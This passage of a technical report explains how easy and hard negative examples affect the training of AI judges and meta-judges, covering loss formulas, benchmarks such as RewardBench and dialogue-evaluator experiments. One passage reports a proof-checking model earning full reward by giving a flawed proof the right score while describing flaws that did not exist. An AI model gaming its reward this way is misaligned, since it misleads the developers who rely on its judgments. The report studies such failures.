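# Trivially easy negatives in training models to judge other models' judgments

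## What does it mean to train a judge of judgments, and what is a negative?

Developers of large language models, which are programs that write text in reply to a prompt, need a way to tell good replies from bad ones. An answer key is enough for a multiple-choice test, but no such key exists for an essay or a piece of medical advice, and expert readers are slow, expensive and not always consistent. Older automatic measures, such as BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries, count the words a text shares with a reference text, so they work badly when two good answers can look quite different. Developers therefore began to ask one model to grade another's output. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe this practice as an attempt to combine the scale of automatic measures with an expert's careful reading.

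A model in this role is called a judge, and its whole output is a judgment, which usually consists of some reasoning and a verdict. The verdict can be a score (such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100), a yes or no, a choice between two answers or, more rarely, a choice from a longer list. It is useful to distinguish the reasoning from the verdict because a judge can reach the right verdict through bad reasoning.

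### Answers, judgments, and judgments of judgments

A model answers a question. A judge reads the question and the answer, and evaluates the answer. A meta-judge reads the question, the answer and the judgment, and evaluates the judgment. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes judges from meta-judges in the same way. A meta-judge that evaluates checks of proofs or solutions is usually called a meta-verifier. One model can fill all three roles. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a single model answers, grades its answers and then compares its own gradings.

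One of the two main jobs of judges is scoring benchmarks. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early test of the idea, had models grade six chatbots' answers to 80 questions and compared those grades with the votes of 58 people, mostly graduate students.

A judge's other job is to supply rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that scored highly. When there is no answer key, the score can come from a judge, which is then called a reward model. Developers may train the judge first. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), judges learn to match a stronger "gold-standard" judge before they supply rewards for a second model.

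A model trained on a judge's rewards can learn the judge's mistakes and sometimes magnify them. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with another small model as the judge. The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that Llama answered correctly. The judge, set to a strict threshold, rejected eleven of those twelve answers. It rejected Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic even though it gave that answer a 0.96 probability of being correct, because the threshold was 0.98. After training, Llama was tested on questions about former-state capitals that were not in the training data, and it refused to answer 98% of those it had previously got right. To check the cause, Yue and Vance took a more lenient set of verdicts and changed only the twelve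 by hand. Llama refused 5% of such questions when all twelve answers were accepted in training, and 90% when all twelve were rejected.

This experiment used judges of answers and no meta-judge, but it shows why someone would want to check a judge before using it as a reward. Checking it with more models helps little if they share its errors. A majority vote of five judges caused the same loss, because the judges had the same doubt about former states.

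A meta-judge checks judgments, and the simplest version is a filter. In *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025) had several models score judgments from 1 to 5 against a written list of criteria, then discarded every judgment that scored below 4.5. Before filtering, 61.7% of the judgments were correct, compared with about 77% of those kept by the best version of the filter. This method involved no training, but a meta-judge can also be used to train a model. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) added one to training in *DeepSeekMath-V2* because their proof-checking model could otherwise earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while describing flaws that did not exist.

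Meta-evaluation measures how good a judge is, using people, known labels or a meta-judge, and leaves the judge unchanged. It is a different activity from training a meta-judge. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test built on medical conversations, includes 29,511 judgments for this purpose, each labelled by two to five physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method for building clinical models, reports an agreement score of 0.698 between its chosen judge and individual physicians, compared with 0.672 among the physicians themselves. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI systems can replicate research papers, needs a judge to grade the attempts, and it measured several candidate judges against human grades for some of the attempts.

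Meta-judge training, by contrast, changes a model to make it better at evaluating judgments. A developer needs examples of good judgments for this and, in most methods, bad ones to compare them with.

### Preference pairs and pairwise accuracy

The standard format for such examples is the preference pair, which consists of two candidates for the same input, one labelled better (chosen) and one labelled worse (rejected). The rejected candidate is the negative. The candidates are two answers to one question when training a judge, and two judgments of one answer when training a meta-judge. Findings from one level may not apply to the other, even though the format is otherwise the same.

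Suppose that a judge gives each candidate a score. The margin of a pair is

margin = score(chosen) − score(rejected),

and the judge wins the pair if the margin is above zero. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that it wins. A judge that tosses a coin wins half of them, so the floor for a useful judge is 50%, and an accuracy of 60% is much less impressive than it sounds. A result well below 50% is informative too. It means that the judge has picked up on something real in the pairs and prefers the wrong side of it. Small sets need some care: on 100 pairs, a coin will land anywhere from about 40% to 60% without anything interesting going on. And the measure ignores the size of the margin, so a pair won by a hair counts as much as a pair won by a mile.

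The best-known test of this kind is *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which compares reward models. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately, and the higher-scoring answer wins. The items fall into four categories.

| Category | Pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A reply from a strong model, or one with a very high rating | A reply from a weaker model, or one with a much lower rating |
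| Chat Hard | 456 | A good reply to the request | Often a reply with a slightly lower rating, or a well-written reply to a slightly different request |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal of a dangerous or offensive request (490 pairs), or help with a harmless question that contains an alarming word (250 pairs) | Compliance where refusal was right, or refusal where help was right |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code (984 pairs) or a reference solution in mathematics (447 pairs) | Code with a bug, or a model's incorrect solution |

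A fifth part, Prior Sets, collects older test data and counts half as much as each of the others in the overall score. The categories differ a good deal in how close the two answers are. Some Chat pairs set a reply rated 10 out of 10 against a reply rated 1. Most of the Chat Hard pairs come from LLMBar, a collection that includes many pairs made to fool model judges, and in some of the Reasoning pairs the good and the bad code differ by one or two tokens (the word fragments a model reads). RewardBench's successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), is harder throughout, and scores on it are about 20 points lower on average. Every candidate in RewardBench is an answer, so the benchmark measures judges. Applying its results to meta-judges requires an argument that judging judgments is like judging answers.

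### One question and its wrong answers

In this example, the question is how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth. The answer is about 8 minutes and 20 seconds, according to NASA's *All About the Sun*. This can be calculated by dividing 150 million kilometres by 300,000 kilometres per second, which gives 500 seconds. The chosen answer gives both the time and the calculation. The four rejected answers below are ordered from the easiest to reject to the hardest.

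1. **The pasta recipe.** "Bring a large pot of salted water to the boil." It has nothing to do with the question. A rule that looks for the word "Sun" catches it.
2. **The empty reply.** "Great question! The time depends on several factors, which scientists have studied closely." The vocabulary fits and the reply commits itself to nothing. A rule that looks for a number catches it.
3. **The distance answer.** "The Sun is about 150 million kilometres from the Earth." This is true, fluent and on the subject, and it contains a number. It is a good answer to "how far is the Sun?", and in fact *Solar Vital Statistics*, a page of facts for the public, opens its reply to that question this way. To reject it, a judge should hold the answer against the question that someone actually asked, although a rule that looks for the word "minutes" would get by.
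4. **The wrong-speed answer.** "Light travels at 30,000 kilometres per second and the Sun is 150 million kilometres away, so sunlight takes 8 minutes and 20 seconds." The time is right. The speed has lost a zero, and the figures as given would make it 83 minutes and 20 seconds. A judge has to know the speed of light or do the division.

A negative is easy if the model in training, or a simple rule, can already tell it from the good example almost every time. The pasta recipe is an irrelevant negative, a kind of easy negative that does not address the input at all. The wrong-speed answer is a hard negative because it resembles the good answer, and finding out why it is worse takes some evaluation. RewardBench has examples similar to both harder cases, in the LLMBar pairs whose rejected reply suits a similar request and in the code pairs that differ by a token or two.

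A candidate labelled "worse" that is actually as good or better is a mislabelled negative rather than a hard one. Suppose that the rejected answer reads "about 500 seconds", with sound working. That is the same as 8 minutes and 20 seconds, so the label is wrong, and training on it teaches the judge something false.

The next level up is judging the wrong-speed answer. In this example, the marking scheme gives a full mark for the right time with sound working, half a mark for the right time with an error in the working, and nothing otherwise. A good judgment awards half a mark and explains that the stated speed is ten times too low.

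The easiest judgment to reject is about a different answer: "No marks, because the recipe never states how much salt to use." A meta-judge can dismiss it without knowing anything about light, speed or marking. A harder one to reject cites an error that the answer doesn't contain: "No marks, because the answer places the Sun only 15 million kilometres away." That judgment has the right subject and tone, so the meta-judge can catch it only by checking the answer, which gives 150 million.

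The hardest of the three reaches the right verdict for a wrong reason: "Half a mark. The time is right, but the working treats the distance as fixed, and the Earth's orbit is an ellipse." The orbit is an ellipse, but the distance only varies from 147 to 152 million kilometres over the year. This changes the travel time by ten seconds at most, so treating the distance as fixed is not an error in a rounded answer. The judge has missed the actual error, which is the zero lost from the speed. To reject this judgment, a meta-judge has to find that error on its own.

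Judges do produce judgments like the last two. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, asked data scientists to review the errors that model judges had flagged in the work of AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps. The reviewers sorted each flag into "spot on", right place but poor reasoning, or "should not have flagged". For the best judge, agreement with the reviewers was about 88% on where the error was and about 65% on what was wrong there. Pisupati and colleagues also point out that most meta-evaluation compares final verdicts with human ones and ignores the reasoning. The filter that Li and colleagues built has this limit, since it counts a judgment as correct if its verdict matches the label, and so it would accept the remark about the ellipse.

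In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) call a correct verdict given for an unsound reason "spurious correctness". In their example, a user froze during a presentation, and the judge rightly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one but gives the sympathetic reply's bulleted list as the reason. On one benchmark, two judges had almost the same accuracy, 74.7% and 74.1%, but the reasoning behind their correct verdicts failed to match the reference reasons in 59% of cases for one and 40% for the other. A third model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote or compiled the reference reasons and also decided what matched them, so the exact percentages deserve some doubt. The gap between the two judges is more reliable, because both were checked the same way.

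### Easy for which model?

Models do not all share the order from recipe to wrong speed, though it looks natural to a human reader. Lambert and colleagues report results for Starling-RM-34B, a dedicated reward model, and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a general chat model whose preferences they took from the probabilities it assigned to each answer. On 37 pairs of replies with similar ratings, Starling chose correctly in 91.9% and Qwen in 67.6%. On 134 pairs in which the rejected reply suited a neighbouring request, as the distance answer does, Starling chose correctly in 31.3% and Qwen in 83.6%. Starling therefore preferred the answer to the wrong question about two times in three, far too often to be chance.

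Qwen even did worse on the Chat category (57.3%) than on Chat Hard (70.2%). A benchmark is called "hard" because its makers expected it to be difficult or because most models found it so, but difficulty depends on the model as well as the text. It also changes as a model trains. A negative that a judge gets wrong at the start of training may be trivial to it a few thousand examples later, so sorting a collection into easy and hard once is not enough.

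The worry about easy negatives is that if every rejected judgment in the training data resembles the complaint about salt, a meta-judge can pick the better judgment in every pair by checking the subject matter, and never learn to look for a lost zero. There is no established research programme on this worry, so anyone who wants to assess it has to draw on several literatures, most of which concern something else.

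Research on document retrieval, where a model learns to match documents to search queries, has studied hard negatives and how they fail. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) reports that negatives written by a language model carry traces of style, which the learner can pick up on instead of relevance. On training models to reason, *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) argues that models quickly learn to avoid obvious mistakes and learn more from plausible ones. Experiments on training models to judge answers are closer to this report's topic, but they don't cover judging another model's judgments.

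There is little research on meta-judges, as Silva and colleagues note. They list its limitations as small datasets, a bias towards high scores, simplified designs and sensitivity to prompts, but they don't discuss how hard the rejected judgments were. They also report one result that seems to favour easy negatives. When a judge was trained on preference pairs made from its own judgments, pairs with a wider gap in score produced better judges. But both judgments in each pair concerned the same input, so even with a wide gap, the rejected one was a worse assessment of that input rather than a judgment about something unrelated.

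## Why might an easy negative teach almost nothing?

A model may already score an easy negative so far below the better judgment in the pair that training hardly changes the model, or it may learn the wrong thing from the pair, such as checking only the subject. The first problem mostly wastes time and money, but the second is worse because it produces a judge that looks almost perfect on its training data and does badly on close cases.

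The formulas below contain only scores and probabilities, so they apply to both a judge of answers and a meta-judge. None of the experiments in this section involved training a meta-judge, so their results may not apply to one.

### A pair that the judge already wins barely moves it

The usual way to train a reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into a chance of winning:

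P(chosen wins) = σ(margin) = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)).

The function σ, called the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A margin of 0 gives a 50% chance, and a margin of 2 gives 88%. Training then tries to make this loss small:

loss = −log σ(margin).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward, so adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing.

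A model learns by taking small steps that reduce the loss, and the steeper the loss, the larger the step. The slope with respect to the margin is

d(loss) / d(margin) = σ(margin) − 1 = −σ(−margin).

The size of the push is therefore σ(−margin), which is simply the chance that the judge still gives to the wrong candidate.

| Margin | Chance given to the chosen candidate | Loss | Size of the push |
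|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

A pair with a margin of 0.5 gets roughly 150 times the push of a pair with a margin of 6. If a training set holds 90 pairs like the pasta recipe, all at a margin of 6, and 10 close pairs at 0.5, the pushes from the easy pairs add up to about 0.22 and those from the close pairs to about 3.8. The easy pairs take up 90% of the computing but supply about 6% of the push. The loss shifts the weight to the hard pairs without any help from the developer, which helps only if the data contains some.

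The push on the margin is not the whole step, however. In the standard design, a language model turns the prompt and the answer into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and a final linear layer turns that list into a score. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the gradient for the final layer has the size

σ(−margin) × distance between the two representations.

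An upper bound of the same form holds for the rest of the network if the network is reasonably smooth. A recipe and an explanation of sunlight are probably far apart, while two explanations that differ only by a missing zero are close together. The recipe pair therefore moves the model more when the margins are equal.

Xie and colleagues checked this on RewardBench. Among pairs with nearly the same margin, the gradient grew with the distance. The Reasoning category, where good and bad code can be almost identical, had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients. When they rescaled the loss to cancel the distance, accuracy on Reasoning rose by about five points on average across four combinations of small model and dataset. Accuracy on Chat Hard changed by at most about half a point. So distance seems to explain part of why close pairs are hard to learn from, but clearly not all of it.

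Easy negatives have most of their influence at the start of training, because the two factors work in opposite directions and their balance changes over time. Before a new scoring layer has learned anything, all margins are near zero and every pair gets about the same push of 0.5, so the far-apart pairs produce the largest updates. As their margins grow, their push shrinks and they contribute less.

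### The same factor in direct preference optimization

Many judges write out their reasoning and verdict as text and never produce a separate score. A developer can train such a judge on pairs of judgments with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced as a way to learn from preferences without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning stage. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model, called the reference, and defines the score of a text as

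score(text) = β × log [ P_model(text) / P_reference(text) ],

where β is a constant that the developer sets. The score is positive if training has made the text more likely than it was, and negative if training has made it less likely. The margin and the loss then follow as before. Each step makes the chosen text more likely and the rejected text less likely, and the factor β × σ(−margin) multiplies both changes. Rafailov and colleagues found that this weighting does real work, since a simpler version without it could make the model degenerate.

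A DPO margin measures how far the model has moved from its reference, so every pair starts at zero. Even if the model already assigns a very low probability to the complaint about salt, the pair's gradient has a weight of 0.5 on the first step. That weight probably falls quickly when the rejected judgment is irrelevant. With β at 0.1, a margin of 6 requires the log-odds between the two texts to shift by 60. Spread over two judgments of 300 tokens each, that is 0.1 per token, or about a 10% change in each token's probability. The model can reach that margin by making recipe words slightly less likely everywhere, without evaluating anything.

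*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train a model to answer school mathematics questions. Random, unrelated answers were the least useful of the four grades of negative it tested.

### Groups of verdicts that all agree

Reinforcement learning can lose its signal more abruptly. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and similar methods, the judge writes several judgments of the same item, and each one earns a reward, for example 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The method then compares each reward with the group's average:

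advantage = reward − average reward of the group.

Training makes judgments with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight judgments in a group reach the correct verdict, the average is 1, every advantage is 0, and the item contributes nothing.

If the samples are independent, the chance that all eight verdicts are correct is the judge's accuracy on that item to the eighth power. That is about 92% at 99% accuracy and about 2% at 60% accuracy. In a batch of 90 items at 99% and 10 items at 60%, about 83 of the 100 groups would give no signal, and the developer would still have generated eight judgments for each. The few easy groups that do contain a mistake can carry a strong signal, because many versions of the method also divide by the spread of the rewards. In a group with seven correct verdicts and one wrong one, this division changes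 the wrong verdict's advantage from −0.875 to about −2.6.

A group with eight wrong verdicts is equally useless. If the judge gets an item right only 1% of the time, 92% of its groups are unanimously wrong. If we ignore the division by spread, the average push towards the correct verdict is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the judge's accuracy on the item. This is 0.24 at 60% accuracy and about 0.01 at both 99% and 1%. The Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast, pushes hardest on the pairs that the judge gets most badly wrong. Replacing easy negatives with very hard ones may therefore help a reward model but give little training signal to a judge trained on groups of verdicts.

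All of this assumes that the reward depends only on the verdict. If it also depends on the reasoning, as it does with the meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2, eight correct verdicts can receive different rewards, and even an easy item can teach the judge something about giving sound reasons.

### How a judge can learn the topic and little else

A fading signal would be harmless if the judge had learned the right thing before it faded. A small example shows how it might not. Take a judge that reads just two features off an answer, its topic match and its correctness, and adds them up with weights a and b:

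score = a × topic match + b × correctness.

In every training pair, the rejected answer resembles the pasta recipe. The chosen answer is ahead by 1 in topic match but by only 0.2 in correctness, since a recipe can be perfectly accurate about pasta. The margin on each pair is therefore a + 0.2b.

Both weights start at zero and are trained with plain gradient descent. For a linear score, each step adds to the weights in proportion to the difference in the features, so a always grows five times as fast as b. The margin reaches 6 when a is about 5.77 and b is about 1.15. The judge then gives the right answer a probability of 99.75% on every training pair, so its training accuracy looks excellent.

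When the judge compares two answers that are equally on topic, and one is ahead by 0.2 in correctness, the margin is only 0.2 × 1.15 = 0.23. The difference in correctness is the same as in the training pairs, but the judge now prefers the better answer by only about 56%. If the wrong answer's topic match is higher by 0.05, perhaps because it repeats more words from the question, it gains 0.05 × 5.77 = 0.29, and the judge picks it instead.

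More training on the same kind of pair does not fix this. Doubling both weights raises the margin on the training pairs to 12, but the judge still picks the same wrong answer, with more confidence. The mistake also sets in early, because the first step fixes the ratio of the two weights. With a step size of 1, the judge needs about 8 steps to reach a margin of 2, about 50 more to reach 4, and about 340 more to reach 6.

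However, three more steps of the same size on the pair that the judge just got wrong are enough to reverse that verdict. In this example at least, the problem is data that contains only easy negatives, and mixing in a few close pairs would change the result.

Zhao makes the same point about real preference data, without the arithmetic. If every rejected answer is obviously bad, Zhao warns, a model trained on the data may learn coarse preferences about refusals or format and miss subtle differences in truthfulness. The warning is plausible, but Zhao offers no experiment to support it.

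One convenient assumption in the example is that the weights start at zero. A modern judge starts as a language model that has already learned a good deal, and gradient descent adds to that learning without erasing it. If b starts at 3, training to a margin of 6 gives weights of about 5.19 for topic match and 4.04 for b. On the tricky pair with the extra 0.05 in topic match, the margin goes from 0.60 before training to 0.55 after it. The judge still ranks the pair correctly but gains nothing from the training, which is perhaps the likelier outcome for a strong model.

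The result also depends on the optimiser. Developers usually train language models with Adam or one of its relatives, which scale each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradient. Under Adam, a and b would grow at the same rate, and the margin would reach 6 when both equal 5. The pair that differs only in correctness would then have a margin of 1, a 73% preference, and the extra 0.05 in topic match would no longer mislead the judge. In a real network no single weight represents correctness, so Adam would correct the imbalance much less cleanly. The example shows that easy pairs can produce a shortcut, but not how often they do.

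For a meta-judge, the two features might be whether a judgment discusses the right answer and whether it finds the real error. The complaint about salt does neither, but the first failure is far easier to detect. The arithmetic is the same, though the values of 1 and 0.2 are invented and real pairs of judgments may differ by other amounts.

### What contrastive learning adds

The most developed theory of hard negatives comes from contrastive learning, which trains a model to place related items close together and unrelated ones far apart. The model sees an item (the anchor), a related item (the positive) and some unrelated ones (the negatives). If s is a candidate's similarity to the anchor, a common loss is

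loss = −log [ e^s(positive) / ( e^s(positive) + sum of e^s(negative) ) ].

With a single negative, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. With several, the gradient on each negative's score equals that negative's share of the denominator, so an irrelevant negative again has almost no gradient.

*Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a negative should truly belong to a different class from the anchor, and that the most useful negatives are those the model currently represents as similar to the anchor. Its method favours such negatives by weighting each one by e^(β × similarity). β controls how strongly the weighting favours hard negatives and is unrelated to the β in DPO.

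Their main theorem concerns an extreme case in which every item belongs to one of a finite number of hidden classes, no negative shares the anchor's class, negatives are unlimited, and training always uses the hardest ones. Under these conditions, the best possible model maps each class to a single point and keeps every point as far as possible from its nearest neighbour. A second theorem shows that when a model is close to this optimum, the simple rule of picking the nearest class classifies items with few errors. This guarantee also covers classes of unequal size, though it weakens as the rarest class gets rarer.

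Part of the gain was faster training. On the image collection STL10, training with harder negatives took 60 passes through the data to match what ordinary training reached in 400. Robinson and colleagues suspect that hard negatives helped by supplying a gradient that was not negligible, whereas the gradient from easy ones fades. Raising β further did not always help, because without labels the hardest "negatives" often belong to the anchor's own class. Such mislabelled negatives push the model the wrong way. For recommender systems, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Hard Negative Sampling via Large Language Models for Recommendation* that the resulting bias grows in proportion to the share of mislabelled negatives.

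Zhang and Stratos (2021), in *Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation*, studied a task with known labels, in which a model had to match a phrase in a text to the description of the right person, place or event among tens of thousands. Ideally, training would compare the right description with every other one, but that takes too much computation, so developers compare it with a small sample. Zhang and Stratos analyzed how much the gradient from the sample differs from the ideal gradient. They proved that the gap vanishes if the negatives come from the model's own probability distribution and the model already matches the true distribution. This result describes the end of training, and only a rougher approximation suggests that the gap shrinks along the way.

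The paper also includes a small simulation with 1,000 labels and four sampled negatives per step. With random negatives, the sampled loss quickly fell to zero because the model could easily tell the right label from the random ones, but the gap between the two gradients remained. A developer who watched only this loss would have concluded that the model had finished learning. With hard negatives, the sampled loss stayed close to the ideal one, and the gap disappeared as the model improved.

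An example from the same work shows the shortcut. One test passage, from an encyclopedia of a fictional world, mentioned the destruction of a city called Mournhold. The model trained on random negatives returned characters and places whose names appeared in the passage, while the model trained on hard negatives ranked the right entry, "Sack of Mournhold", fourth. Across the test, hard negatives helped most where the phrase in the passage and the right entry had few words in common. Zhang and Stratos suggest that matching words is enough to tell the right entry from random negatives in training, but not from hard ones, though they didn't test this hypothesis separately.

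The simplest model tested placed the right entry among its top 64 results in 81.8% of cases after training on random negatives and in 84.9% after training on hard ones. An older word-matching method did so in 69.1%. So this model learned a great deal from random negatives, and hard ones added about three points. An even mix of random and hard negatives did about as well as hard ones alone.

Random negatives may have worked so well partly because each phrase had 63 of them. If one entry in a thousand is confusable with the right one, a random draw of 63 includes such an entry about 6% of the time, which happens often over a training run. A preference pair has only one rejected candidate, so a random draw would include a confusable one far less often.

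Later theory has made the case for hard negatives more precise but in one respect weaker. Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Hard-Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning*, proved that when labels are known and classes are equally common, training with ordinary negatives has the same best solution as training with hard ones, so ordinary negatives are enough in principle. In their experiments, however, training with ordinary negatives from a random start got stuck in a poor solution that used only a few of the available dimensions. Moderately hard negatives, together with a limit on the length of the representations, let the model reach the best solution. Jiang and colleagues also point out that the earlier theorem by Robinson's group holds only in the limit of infinitely many negatives and infinite hardness. *InfoNCE* (2024) describes a way to get an effect similar to that of hard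 negatives without choosing different ones, by altering the existing examples so that positives look less like the anchor and negatives more like it.

The theorem about equal solutions assumes that ordinary negatives come from every class other than the anchor's, including its closest neighbours. It does not apply when the rejected judgments are all about the wrong answer, because none of them is a close neighbour. Nothing in the loss then forces the model to separate a sound judgment from a subtly bad one. Judgments also don't fall neatly into classes, since a judge can find the right error and still give the wrong mark. So although the loss formula can be used to train judges of judgments, the theorems about its best solution mostly don't carry over.

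### When easy pairs still teach

None of this applies to a model that cannot yet tell relevant from irrelevant. Its margins on easy pairs are close to zero or negative, so each pair gives it a push of 0.5 or more, and the large distance between the candidates makes the steps even larger. Some judges have this problem with pairs that a person would find easy. Starling, the reward model that usually preferred the answer to a neighbouring question, would get a strong push from the distance answer in the sunlight example. A developer can check for this with little effort by measuring the model's margins before training starts.

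Supervised training on written judgments is also different. The model sees an item with a good judgment and learns to predict that judgment one token at a time. The push on each token is 1 minus the probability the model gave it. This formula has no margin, so an easy item produces a smaller push only if the text of its judgment is more predictable.

An easy item can therefore still teach a method. Suppose the judgment of the pasta recipe restates the question, lists the time and the calculation that a good answer needs, and records a check for each that finds it missing. Training on that judgment gives the model practice in the procedure it would need for the wrong-speed answer, though not in the division. If the judgment reads only "off topic, no marks", the model soon predicts those words with near certainty, and this item too then provides little further training signal.

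## What happened when dialogue evaluators learned from random replies?

Chatbot researchers tried irrelevant negatives on a large scale from about 2017. They trained small models, usually called evaluators, to score a chatbot's reply to a conversation, and most of the bad examples were replies taken from other conversations. These evaluators judge replies, so the results below concern judges, not meta-judges.

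### Negatives that cost nothing

Scoring a reply by the words it shares with a reference reply works especially badly for small talk, because very different replies can be good. If someone says they like dancing and asks about your hobbies, you could reply "I paint" or complain about having no free time. An evaluator could instead learn from human ratings, but it needed a great many of them.

Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017), in *RUBER*, found a way to do without the ratings. They collected 1.4 million messages and replies from Douban, a Chinese forum, and trained a model to score each real reply above a reply picked at random from the same collection. The loss for one pair was

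loss = max(0, Δ − score(real reply) + score(random reply)),

where Δ is a gap that the developer sets. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this one gives a pair no push at all once the real reply is ahead by Δ.

Random replies make convenient negative examples because they are free and almost unlimited, and a reply to one conversation is nearly always a bad reply to another. The method also worked by the standards of the time. Nine volunteers rated the replies of two chatbots, and the scores from Tao and colleagues' model correlated with their ratings at 0.43 and 0.41 (1 would be perfect agreement). For the best version of BLEU, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.15. When Tao and colleagues combined their model with a measure of similarity to a reference reply, the correlations rose to about 0.46 and 0.45, close to the average correlations between the volunteers, 0.49 and 0.47.

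Other evaluators followed, including *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020), which needed no reference reply. Some researchers already had doubts about using random replies as negatives. *PONE* (2020) argued that these replies were so poor that a model trained on them learned a boundary between good and bad replies that lay far from the real one. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) describes SSREM, an evaluator that replaced the single random reply with harder ones chosen according to who was speaking. But researchers had no good collection of hard negatives on which to test these ideas.

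### The test that random training failed

*Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset called DailyDialog++. It has about 19,000 short conversations with five relevant replies each. For each of 11,429 of these conversations, annotators also wrote five "adversarial" negatives, which are replies that reuse words from the conversation, or closely related words, but make no sense in it. In one conversation, a speaker boasts of doing 30 push-ups a minute. "Watch me do it" is a relevant reply, and "Push up the window and look out for a minute" is an adversarial negative.

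Sai and colleagues also drew five random negatives for each conversation, leaving out short replies that would suit almost anything. Annotators checked 500 of these negatives and found that 95% were irrelevant. If the other 5% were acceptable replies, they were mislabeled, and even a perfect evaluator would score only about 97.5% on a test that is half random negatives.

For each conversation in the test, an evaluator accepts or rejects each of five relevant replies and five negatives, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Each cell below shows percent accuracy with random negatives, then with adversarial negatives.

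| Evaluator | Trained on random negatives | Trained on adversarial negatives | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT regressor | 73.4 / 67.6 | 69.9 / 75.9 | 72.8 / 74.6 |
| BERT+DNN | 74.7 / 60.1 | 60.5 / 87.7 | 73.9 / 86.6 |
| RUBER | 78.2 / 65.0 | 70.8 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 83.9 |
| RUBER-Large | 82.4 / 68.9 | 64.0 / 90.5 | 79.9 / 86.5 |
| DEB | 88.3 / 66.8 | 86.2 / 82.0 | 88.7 / 92.7 |

After training on random negatives, every evaluator did worse on the adversarial set. The best one, DEB, fell by more than 21 points to 66.8% accuracy, and even that overstates how well it handled adversarial replies. It accepted 87.9% of the relevant replies but rejected only 45.6% of the adversarial ones, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

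Training on random negatives improved DEB's accuracy on the harder adversarial set, but not by much for the quantity of data. DEB is a version of BERT, an older language model, with extra training on hundreds of millions of Reddit exchanges and an equal number of random replies. That extra training raised accuracy on the random set from 72.7% to 84.2%, but on the adversarial set only from 58.1% to 59.8%. A last round of training on DailyDialog++, again with random negatives, added about four points on the random set and seven on the adversarial set.

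Adding a few adversarial negatives helped far more. When Sai and colleagues added 1% of their adversarial replies (five for each of 100 conversations) to the random negatives, the share of adversarial replies that DEB rejected rose from 45.6% to 70.9%.

The middle column of the table shows that training on adversarial negatives alone also causes problems. RUBER-Large trained this way got 90.5% on the adversarial set but only 64.0% on the random one. A reply unrelated to the conversation should be easier to reject than one that echoes it, so RUBER-Large had clearly not learned relevance. It may have learned to penalize replies that echo the conversation. It may also have learned to penalize longer replies, since the adversarial replies average 13.8 words and the relevant ones 10.1. Sai and colleagues didn't separate these explanations, but either would be a new shortcut in place of the old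 one.

### Making hard negatives by machine

Writing good adversarial replies by hand is slow and costs money. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, automated this in two ways. Their "mask-and-fill" method blanks out parts of a suitable reply, or of another line that resembles the conversation, and has a language model fill the gaps using a different conversation as context. The result keeps some of the right vocabulary but includes wrong names, times or details. Their "Key-sem" method has a model reply to a different conversation using keywords from the original one, or words related to them. For example, when one speaker asks how long it took to get a license, the generated reply is "We will bring our license and documents."

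In *PNEG*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write negative replies. They showed it two conversations with human-written adversarial replies, then asked for five irrelevant replies containing keywords from a third conversation. This cost about three cents per conversation, roughly a tenth of what human writers cost, but produced more mislabelled negatives. Reviewers judged 4.2% of the GPT-3 replies to be acceptable, compared with 2.4% for mask-and-fill and 1.4% for the human-written ones.

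Both groups trained BERT models and tested them on DailyDialog++. Gupta and colleagues report accuracy, while Lee and colleagues report R@1, the share of conversations in which the model ranks the real reply first among six. Random guessing would give an R@1 of 0.167. Every training mix included random negatives, and the first column lists what the developers added to them.

| Added negatives | Accuracy, random set (Gupta) | Accuracy, adversarial set (Gupta) | R@1, random set (Lee) | R@1, adversarial set (Lee) |
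|---|---|---|---|---|
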